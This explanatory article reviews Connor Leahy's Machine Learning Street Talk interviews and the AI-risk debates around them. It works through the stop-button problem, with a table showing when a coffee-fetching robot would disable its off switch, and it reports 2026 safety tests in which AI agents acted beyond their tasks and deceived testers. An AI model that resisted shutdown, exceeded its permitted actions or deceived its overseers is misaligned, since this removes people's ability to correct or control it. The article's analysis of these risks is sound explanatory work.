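# Connor Leahy's interviews on Machine Learning Street Talk, 2020–2025

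## The podcast, its guest and the interviews

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded the open-source research group EleutherAI in 2020, ran the AI safety company Conjecture from 2022 until 2026, and now directs the American work of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligent AI. Between November 2020 and March 2025 he gave six long interviews to Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a technical podcast and YouTube channel about AI. The first came out a few months after OpenAI's text-writing model GPT-3, when few people outside the field had used anything like it. By the time of the last interview, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

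Leahy's warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which existed when he spoke. An AGI could do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in practically every field, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes economic, scientific and military ability. The essay, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the argument that AI could cause human extinction. It argues that progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

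Alignment is the attempt to break that chain by making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the alignment researcher, Patel (2026) describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Doing it the way we mean is the difficult part, because a system can follow an instruction literally and still do something nobody wanted.

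### Machine Learning Street Talk

Tim Scarfe, who was innovation CTO at the company XRAI Glass in 2023, runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). In early episodes, in 2020, he discussed research papers with Yannic Kilcher and Connor Shorten. Kilcher has a doctorate in AI from ETH Zurich and explains such papers on his own popular YouTube channel. In an interview with the software company DagsHub, he described himself as one of the people who started MLST. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, joined as a host in 2020. Kilcher was still on the panel when MLST interviewed the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio in February 2022. Duggar appears regularly, but the show's current description no longer mentions Kilcher.

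The hosts usually publish conversations of one to three hours, with a list of chapters and references. In an early blurb, they described Machine Learning Street Talk as "quite a technical podcast" with interviews of people who write machine learning papers. In a later one, they called it "ridiculously technical" and said they believed strongly in diversity of thought and wanted to avoid hype "where possible". They now say they cover the main ideas in AI "with the hype surgically removed".

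The guest list supports the claim of diversity. Machine Learning Street Talk has published a video of more than four hours in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the extinction argument, talks with the physicist Stephen Wolfram. It has also published more than two hours with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, titled "AI should NOT be regulated at all!"

The hosts are doubtful about extinction risk from AI. In March 2023, Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#111* (2023), an episode about that letter, give four objections: countries compete, progress is unstoppable, a pause would forgo benefits, and people should manage risks instead of avoiding them. In the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024), the hosts added a disclaimer that they endorsed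 neither the belief that AGI could become an agent that threatens human existence nor the opposing views of effective accelerationism (e/acc). That movement wants people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The hosts called both positions "quite extreme". More recently, the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's interview with the neuroscientist Jeff Beck praise his relative lack of worry about rogue superintelligence as "refreshingly grounded".

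These remarks all date from 2023 or later, so they are weak evidence of what the hosts thought in 2020. Their opinions were changing at that time, at least on the abilities of language models. Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020) has a chapter headed "GPT-3, we have changed our minds".

### Leahy's career

Leahy first drew attention in 2019, as a student, by trying to copy GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Both are language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained GPT-2 for that one task on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write coherent paragraphs and, in a rudimentary way, translate, summarise and answer questions, without having been trained to do so.

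A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the model's predictions. OpenAI made GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to about 1.5 billion. The larger ones tended to write better, so the company at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists what OpenAI feared from the others: fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released the larger versions in stages, the largest nine months after the first.

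Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he recounts asking a Google programme for researchers for computing power and, to his surprise, usually getting what he asked for. He ended up with a cluster of Google's AI chips that he thought was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for about a week. The project took him some 200 hours, most of them in the university's computer lab, and €600–800 of his own money. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

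He never published it. Solaiman and colleagues record that he changed his mind after talking with researchers. The model also turned out to be much worse than he had thought. In Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) he gives its results on three standard tests of text prediction, on which a lower score is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
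| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in his first evaluation, including letting training data mix with test data, and to acting rashly once he had second thoughts. He doubted the model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. But he believed he had found the faults in his setup and that they were easy to fix, and he thought someone else could use the model as a shortcut to a stronger one. Publishing it would also have undercut his message.

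Withholding his model had very little effect on what became publicly available. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible, and OpenAI released its own full version within the year. The episode showed that one determined student with borrowed hardware could largely repeat a leading laboratory's work a few months later, because the training run was small by later standards.

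The usual measure of such a run is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers. To predict one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much as the prediction did. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

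training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, more than any student could borrow. Leahy later argued that governments should cap training compute.

In July 2020 Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI let others use only through an online service. The group published a large collection of training text, The Pile, in December 2020, and then a series of models: GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters that June, and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-J worked and was four times the size of the faulty 1.5-billion-parameter model that Leahy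 had withheld two years earlier. He explained his thinking about such releases in the December 2022 interview.

When Leahy first appeared on the podcast, he was a machine learning engineer at the German company Aleph Alpha, according to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020). EleutherAI was not his paid job. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an applied alignment research company, and became its chief executive. From then on he was a public figure as well as a researcher. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November he took part in the first international AI Safety Summit.

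In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming US Director of ControlAI, which he had already advised. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025.

In 2020, Leahy was an engineer who spent his free time building the kind of system he was warning about. From 2022 to 2025, he ran a company that existed to work on the problem he described and that needed investors. He therefore had a professional stake in his warnings that he did not have in 2020. This matters when weighing what he told MLST, though it does not settle whether the warnings were right.

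### The interviews

Three of the six interviews date from November 2020. The first is a regular interview about alignment. In the other two, Leahy shared the conversation more than he led it. Episode #029 is a loose discussion among four people that covers GPT-3, prompt engineering (wording a model's input so that it does what one wants), financial markets, utilitarian philosophy and whether the universe is infinite. For #031, Machine Learning Street Talk (2020) brought him together with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the claims made for language models, and the AI researcher Walid Saba, after the hosts had experimented with GPT-3.

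Leahy returned to Machine Learning Street Talk after two years, in *#112 AVOIDING AGI APOCALYPSE* (2023). Scarfe recorded the episode in December 2022, within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT, and released it on 2 April 2023, the day after the episode on the pause letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the recording and the release, so the interview was one model generation behind by the time listeners heard it.

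The hosts filmed the 2024 episode on the day Leahy debated Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of e/acc. It compiles conversations with Leahy, a separate interview of about 15 minutes with Daniel Clothiaux, and a closing part with Leahy and Jezos together. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), Leahy appeared with Gabriel Alfour, his colleague at Conjecture and his co-author on *The Compendium*, a long online text about the risks of superintelligence. The notes to that episode include a sponsor's message that a new AGI-focused laboratory in Zurich was hiring engineers.

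| Released | Episode | Length | Interviewers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2020 | AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm | 2 h 5 min | Scarfe, Alex Stenlake, Kilcher | Alignment, switching off an AI system, whether larger models keep gaining abilities |
| 8 November 2020 | #029 | 2 h 51 min as listed | Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher | GPT-3, prompt engineering, markets, alignment |
| 28 November 2020 | #031, with Gary Marcus and Walid Saba | 3 h 44 min as listed | Scarfe, Kilcher, Duggar | Experiments with GPT-3 |
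| 2 April 2023 (recorded December 2022) | #112 Avoiding AGI Apocalypse | 2 h 40 min | Scarfe | ChatGPT, alignment, Conjecture, predicting threats from AGI |
| 21 April 2024 | e/acc, AGI and the future | 1 h 20 min | Not named | e/acc, agency, morality, institutions |
| 30 March 2025 | The Compendium, with Gabriel Alfour | 1 h 37 min | Not named | Superintelligence, regulation, democratic control |

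Two of the listed lengths may be unreliable. The last chapter of #029 starts at 1 hour 46 minutes, so its listed length is probably an hour too long. The length for #031 comes from the same podcast directory, and the audio of that episode is a heavily shortened version of the video.

"Manhattan Project for AI Safety", a video on the MLST channel, is almost certainly the Compendium conversation under another name rather than a seventh interview, since it runs for 1 hour, 37 minutes and 11 seconds and appears among other videos from March 2025. The video next to it, "AI is grown, not designed", is a 42-second clip, probably from the same recording. Leahy also debated the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, the programmer George Hotz and Jezos on the programme. He does not seem to have given MLST another interview since March 2025.

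## The 2020 interviews: why AI would go wrong by default, and what GPT-3 showed

In the notes to Leahy's first interview, Machine Learning Street Talk summed up his view of alignment as "philosophy with a deadline". Philosophers have long asked what a goal is, what makes a choice rational and what people really want, and they could leave these questions open for centuries. The deadline is the arrival of AGI, because the people who build one will need working answers. According to the hosts' summary, Leahy believed that AI "will go wrong by default" and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at growing speed, was near. He thought AGI resembled climate change, but with harder problems, less time and worse consequences.

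Leahy explained his reasoning more fully in two interviews with the podcaster Jim Rutt in 2021. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, he defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and achieve goals. A system that is very good at this may reach its goal in ways its designers never considered, so a small mistake in stating the goal can do great harm. Societies usually correct such mistakes afterwards. Leahy's example was fake video, which he expected politicians to regulate once someone made a fake video of a politician. Correcting a mistake this way requires a second try, and he feared that a sufficiently powerful AI system would do irreversible harm on the first.

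Leahy put AGI five to fifteen years away. Rutt leaned towards 30 or 40 years, which he took to be the experts' median, and wanted to give more weight to people misusing weaker systems in the meantime. Leahy agreed that this emphasis would make sense if AGI were a century off. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

### The fire alarm

The episode's title, "AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm", echoes an essay by Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. Students placed with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time.

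Yudkowsky explains that people in a group watch each other for signs of worry while trying to look calm themselves. An alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others have heard the bell, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because the smoke is "always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. A sceptic can say that each later success didn't need much either. Experts can also fail to see that a breakthrough is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky expected experts to remain divided even if many alarming research papers appeared just before AGI.

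GPT-3 alarmed Leahy, who recalled on The Jim Rutt Show in spring 2021 (*Transcript of Currents 033*) that his jaw dropped when he read the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had done little more than enlarge GPT-2, and the result could do complicated things that nobody had engineered into it. For the first time, he saw a direct path to AGI. He asked Rutt to imagine a visitor from the future handing over a black box that talked like a person, and said he thought anyone would want to investigate it with some concern.

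By Yudkowsky's definition, a fire alarm has to convince everybody at once. GPT-3 could not have been one, because it convinced Leahy but other experts who tried it were unimpressed. Leahy did not call it a fire alarm in that conversation.

### Goals and the stop button

The argument that AGI would be dangerous starts with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This follows easily from Leahy's definition of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, since that skill does not determine which goals to have. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes knowing what is worth wanting will reject the definition. Even if the thesis is true, it means only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible. Whether engineers are likely to build one depends on how they train their systems.

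The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals have reasons to do some of the same things. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any purpose, and so is staying switched on. Leahy told Rutt this was an important crux of his case. He illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and told the story again in 2022 on Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. The robot runs through the wall and over the cat to reach the coffee machine. When its owner rushes to the off button, it blocks the way because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off, "not because it's conscious or it has a will to live".

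A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the robot values a fetched coffee at 1 and nothing else at all. It expects its owner to press the stop button with probability 0.1, and it can disable the button beforehand at a cost of 0.01. Its expected value, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is:

leave the button alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

disable the button: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

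The robot disables the button. It does so whenever the probability of a press, multiplied by the value of the coffee, exceeds what the robot loses by disabling it. With these numbers, any probability above 0.01 is enough.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and it values only coffee. It can disable the button reliably and without punishment. It also learns nothing from the fact that its owner wants to stop it. Changing what the robot values, or what it learns from a press, can reverse the answer:

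| Robot | Leaves button alone | Disables it | Presses it itself | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only coffee | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | Disable |
| Also values shutdown at 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| Also values shutdown at 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.20 | Press |
| Believes a press means that fetching would do harm worth −5 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0 | Leave alone |

Designers could compensate the robot for a shutdown, but the compensation must be between 0.9 and 1. Below 0.9 the robot still disables the button, and above 1 it would rather press the button than fetch the coffee. If disabling the button lowered the robot's utility by only 0.001, the lower limit would rise to 0.99. So this fix is possible in theory, but it requires designers to set the robot's values very precisely.

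The last row follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that a robot that is unsure what people want should treat an attempt to stop it as information. If its owner presses the button only when something is wrong, the robot does better by letting itself be stopped. This makes the robot safe without any special reward, but the approach fails if the robot becomes certain that it knows best or concludes that its owner presses the button by mistake.

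Rutt proposed something simpler, a rule against harming people that takes priority over every task, like the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Leahy asked how anyone would write that as code. Almost any action might harm someone, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would shut itself down at once. A looser rule needs a threshold for acceptable risk, a method of estimating risk and a definition of a human being. This is a good objection to Asimov's wording, but it does not show that every rule would fail. A narrower rule about the button alone would avoid most of these difficulties.

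Rutt also doubted that an AGI had to be an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. Leahy granted that it might not be, but he thought agency could emerge unexpectedly. He described a system that only answers questions and gets a reward when its answers prove correct. Such a system might learn to give advice that makes the world easier to predict, and a world destroyed by nuclear war is very easy to predict. The example assumes that the system plans for rewards far beyond its next answer, and Leahy did not show that training would produce such a system.

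The assumption that an intelligent system maximises expected value is also open to doubt, since people don't. One chapter of the first interview is titled "Humans dont have a coherent utility function". A utility function is a consistent set of values, like the robot's. A later chapter covers Dutch books, the usual argument for consistency. Someone who thinks rain and dry weather are each 60% likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. That person spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. Inconsistent agents can therefore lose money to anyone who notices, which gives them a reason to become consistent. That reason is weak where nobody offers such bets, and people get by with inconsistent values all the time.

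In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several security tests took actions far outside their tasks (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*; Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). These incidents support instrumental convergence because the agents sought access and information as means to a narrow goal, which required no will to live. The incidents do not establish the stop-button result, since the agents were not trying to prevent a shutdown. The testers had also weakened the usual safeguards and asked the agents to hack. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, took the behaviour more seriously because it appeared in models from several companies, even though those companies had strong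 commercial reasons to prevent it.

### Outer and inner alignment

Designers can fail in two places when they give an AI system a goal. One is outer alignment, which means choosing a training target that matches what people want. Leahy's example was the food industry, which he treated as a weak superintelligence that people had set up to feed everyone. It succeeded, but its actual target was selling food that people like to eat, and many of them became overweight. RLHF has the same problem because it trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and people can rate false answers highly.

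Inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt the target. Training adjusts a network until it behaves well on the examples it sees, but more than one goal can produce that behaviour. The standard comparison is evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. This is an example of mesa-optimisation, in which one optimisation process creates a second optimiser with its own aims. The first interview has a chapter headed "Mesa optimisation / humans are misaligned AI".

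This makes the stop button problem harder than it looks in the table. Nobody writes a trained network's values by hand, so a designer who worked out that the robot should value shutdown at 0.95 would still have no way to set that value directly.

It is also compatible with a more hopeful view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes how the AI safety researcher known as Davidad lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 5%. AlphaGo Zero had worried him because it became superhuman at Go without absorbing any human values. Language models start from human writing instead, which Davidad thinks makes them slightly good from the outset. He thinks training on written principles makes them better, and he expects the market to help, since misaligned products don't sell.

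If Davidad is right, the orthogonality thesis can be true even if AI does not go wrong by default. But he also thinks reinforcement learning pushes the other way when a model can cheat the program that marks its answers. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge the hope that alignment will save humanity, partly because AI systems may form goals that conflict with ours. Davidad's argument is a serious objection to Leahy's claim that AI would go wrong by default, though good answers from today's models are limited evidence about systems that can plan for years and know when people are testing them.

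### Why Leahy believed in scaling

Leahy had not always expected neural networks to lead to AGI. In the first interview, the chapter after the one on the scaling hypothesis is titled "Connor thought DL was dead in 2017". DL is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which is the method behind GPT-3. He had changed his mind within three years, which makes it less likely that he was defending an old commitment, but also shows that he could be badly wrong about where the field was going.

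The scaling hypothesis holds that larger models trained on more data with more computing power will keep gaining general abilities. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, admits to having shared the general surprise that GPT-3's enormous size did not bring diminishing returns. In the first Rutt interview, Leahy relied on OpenAI's scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. They take the form of a power law:

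prediction error ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers measure. With b = 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. Leahy said the pattern had held across roughly four orders of magnitude, and that similar laws applied to images, sound, video and mathematics.

A power law predicts how well a model guesses the next word, but not which abilities will come with better guesses. Leahy acknowledged that he could not have predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do. Expecting lower error to lead to general intelligence was therefore a bet. He gave a 10–30% chance that the first AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would simply be a very large model of this type.

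In #029, a week after the first interview, the hosts also spent 13 minutes on their own change of mind about GPT-3, though it is unclear from the chapter heading which way they had moved. They spent the next 20 minutes on prompt engineering, including whether it was a new form of software development, which suggests that they were at least taking the model seriously.

### What Marcus and Saba objected to

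Gary Marcus had stated his objections three months before he appeared in #031. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3's continuation had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but nothing about the world, and that making GPT-2 far larger had not fixed its basic faults.

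Marcus and Davis had limited evidence, because OpenAI had refused them access and a colleague ran a small number of examples for them. They also reported that GPT-3 gave the right answer about the juice when they rephrased the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They thought this made matters worse, since a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

Leahy drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of evidence. He told The Jim Rutt Show that by attributing GPT-3's translations to a masterful French translator, two friends had improved them by several percentage points. He explained that OpenAI had trained the model to continue text plausibly rather than correctly, so given an ordinary prompt, it imitates an ordinary internet user even when it could do better. On this view, one success shows that the model has an ability, even if it fails with other prompts.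 Leahy was right that a few failures cannot prove an inability, but Marcus and Davis were also right that people cannot rely on an ability that depends on the wording of the prompt.

Walid Saba had a more fundamental objection. In the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *NLP is not NLU and GPT-3* (2020), the hosts reported his view that language is hard to understand mainly because people leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", readers can tell that "it" is the trophy only because they know how objects fit into containers. Saba thought a machine needed an explicit, typed ontology, a catalogue of the kinds of things in the world and how they relate. If he was right, no amount of text would be enough, because the text would not contain this knowledge.

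According to the chapter list of *We Got Access To GPT-3!* (#031), the hosts tested GPT-3 on the trophy sentence, sorting, ciphers and Python code. Leahy's part of the episode covers why GPT-3 cannot reason, whether it understood, and the slogan "pattern matching is Turing complete". The slogan means that a system that only recognises and rewrites patterns can, in principle, carry out any computation. This is true of suitable systems and undermines a sharp line between pattern matching and reasoning, but it does not show that GPT-3 had learned to reason. One listener, apparently writing about this episode in New Savanna's *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020), called Leahy "a true believer in machine learning" but agreed that people needed to take GPT-3 seriously.

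### The dispute after the proofs of 2026

AI has since done mathematics that goes well beyond cutting and pasting. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

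These results refute the idea that neural networks trained on data cannot learn to reason. In 2020, Leahy predicted this better than Marcus or Saba did. The two critics may still have described GPT-3 accurately, since a later model's success does not show that GPT-3 understood the grape juice example.

The proofs do not show that scale alone was enough. Developers have added much to their methods since 2020, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they run models as agents with tools. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work. Nobody has run an experiment that isolates the effect of size, so the strict version of the scaling hypothesis remains untested.

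Saba's defenders can add that Lean is a typed formal language, with some of the explicit structure he asked for. But Lean only checks proofs, and a person or a program still has to find them. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. A model can fail a thousand times and still deliver a correct proof because the proof checker rejects every mistake, but medical advice and legal arguments have no such checker.

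The year's events have also borne out much of Yudkowsky's prediction about the fire alarm. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quote Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who wanted people to treat one of the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" and stop making AI smarter. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. There are more signs of danger than in 2020, and people still disagree about them. Yet a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My p(doom) is 17.42*, describes a surge of interest from AI companies and governments after the incidents. If that interest lasts, Yudkowsky was right that no signal would settle the argument, but too pessimistic about what people would do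 while it remained unsettled.

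## The December 2022 interview and his change of mind on releasing models

Scarfe recorded episode #112 with Leahy a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and they spent the first quarter of an hour discussing its success. According to the show's episode notes, Leahy was worried about how quickly companies were developing AI and building it into society, and he argued that people needed to understand these systems better to make them safe.

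He also urged people to stop imagining AI as human-like, which the hosts called "dehumanizing our thinking". ChatGPT makes this hard because it apologises and writes "I", so people may picture a person behind the words and trust the system because it is polite. Others, knowing there is no person, may assume it is harmless because it cannot feel hatred or ambition, but Leahy's coffee robot blocks its own off button without feeling either.

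Another chapter covers the orthogonality thesis and what it means for an AI system to have preferences. Leahy had helped write about this eight months earlier in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which presented EleutherAI's largest model and credited him as one of four contributors to the part on alignment. The paper argued that a language model has no single coherent set of goals, because what it pursues depends on the prompt. But a prompt can also make the model imitate an agent, by having it continue a story about someone working towards a goal.

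This limits the stop-button argument from the earlier interviews, which concerns a robot that calculates how to get coffee. A model that only continues text makes no such calculation. The argument becomes relevant again when developers give the model a task and tools and run it as an agent, as they now routinely do.

The interview ends with "futuristic whack-a-mole", the notes' term for an exchange in which a futurist describes how AGI might cause a disaster, someone else proposes a fix, and the futurist thinks of another disaster. A system smarter than both people could do things neither has imagined, which is a good reason to distrust a list of fixes. It also makes Leahy's position hard to refute, because answering any number of scenarios would not count against it. To show that disaster was likely, not just possible, he needed a separate argument that such a system would pursue harmful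 options.

Two chapters cover how Leahy raised money for Conjecture and how he balanced research with products. In another interview that year, he had explained why he made Conjecture a company rather than a charity. He thought a company could hire more easily and support itself for longer. He also thought GPT-3 had made so many products possible that Conjecture could fund itself by selling fairly dull business software, without advancing the state of the art.

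Leahy admitted in the same interview that making a model do what people want almost always makes it more capable. Safety research could therefore produce something rivals would copy, so Conjecture kept its results private unless it judged them safe to publish. The policy protected against leaks but didn't reduce the company's own temptation to sell its findings.

### The friendly mask

ChatGPT was polite and helpful largely because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. In this method, people compare answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a second network to predict those choices, so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

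training target = predicted rating − β × distance from the original model

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, the model tends to find strange answers that the scoring network likes and people don't.

Leahy objects that RLHF puts a friendly mask on a system nobody understands. He told *Time* in February 2023 that the models were not becoming less alien as they became more powerful, and that an unexpected prompt could make the mask slip. One chapter of episode #112 touches on RLHF, and he discussed it for about twelve minutes in *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter.

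The formula shows why the objection is plausible. People can rate only what they see in an answer, so an honest model and a model that has learned what raters like to hear can get the same score. The penalty is also designed to keep the model close to the original, which engineers had already failed to understand.

Those who see RLHF as real progress can point to a 2022 OpenAI study, in which people preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The RLHF models also made up facts less often and followed instructions in languages that hardly appeared in their fine-tuning data. One would not expect a mere mask to carry over to new cases like this. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in January 2023 as a simple first approach that researchers needed to try before they could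 study its failures and build something better.

The notes to #112 link to an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus on another possible failure, mode collapse. Janus had found that one of OpenAI's models gave nearly the same answer each time to questions that the original GPT-3 answered in varied ways. Janus first blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had trained that model by a different method. The mistake weakens the case against RLHF but also shows how little outsiders knew about the models they were studying.

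The defenders have the stronger argument about everyday use, since the method made models far more helpful and somewhat more truthful. But their evidence does not cover the systems that worry Leahy most, which are more capable than the people rating them and can have flaws that those people cannot see and so cannot mark down.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture published its alternative in February 2023, after Scarfe had recorded #112 but before he released it. Leahy and Alfour called it cognitive emulation (CoEm), which means building AI that reasons in human-like steps people can follow and bound. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview in which Leahy discussed the proposal, describes Conjecture's aim as AI that is "boundable and corrigible". People know in advance what a bounded system cannot do, whatever its goals, and a corrigible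 system lets them correct it or switch it off.

Boundedness spares designers from fixing failures one at a time, because if they know a system's limits, they do not have to imagine every disaster. If a company wanted AI to design a drug, a large model might produce a molecule without anyone knowing why it produced that one. A CoEm system would divide the work much as a human team does. It would search the literature, propose candidates and test them for toxicity, leaving a record that people could check at each stage. Language models could do some of this work, but only in pieces small enough to test.

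Critics mainly objected that Conjecture had not explained how to build such a system or how it would compete. Leahy and Alfour had themselves called the proposal naive in its title. Neural networks became powerful after engineers stopped specifying the steps by hand, so restricting a system to steps that people can follow may make it much weaker. Companies would then have a commercial reason to choose the unrestricted version.

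The steps that people read may also differ from the ones that produce the answer. Black and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a model's written "internal monologue" could become completely detached from how it makes decisions. Small errors would add up, too. If each of 100 steps is what it appears to be with a probability of 99%, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is sound only 37% of the time:

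0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Many leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to inspect. This is not cognitive emulation, because developers train each model as a whole to get better results, and nobody can tell from the written steps what the model will be unable to do.

### What EleutherAI released, and why

Bounded AI seems very different from the work of EleutherAI, where Leahy had helped release language models to the public. None of the chapter headings for #112 mentions releasing models. Leahy's recorded arguments on the subject come from EleutherAI's publications and other interviews.

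| Release | Date | Size | Share of GPT-3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 31 December 2020 | 886 gigabytes of text | – |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters | 1.5% for the larger |
| GPT-J-6B | 9 June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 11% |

The group had hoped to train a model as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a review of its first year that the cloud company CoreWeave had promised enough chips to do this if EleutherAI thanked it prominently and published the weights. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project, and the group never released a model that large. It had left the finished GPT-Neo models on its hard drives for months, because members saw them as proofs of concept and were busy with the many problems in the code. The interest in the models after their release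 surprised the group.

GPT-NeoX-20B was the closest EleutherAI came to replicating GPT-3. Black and colleagues trained it on about 470 billion tokens, using 96 chips for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 18% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

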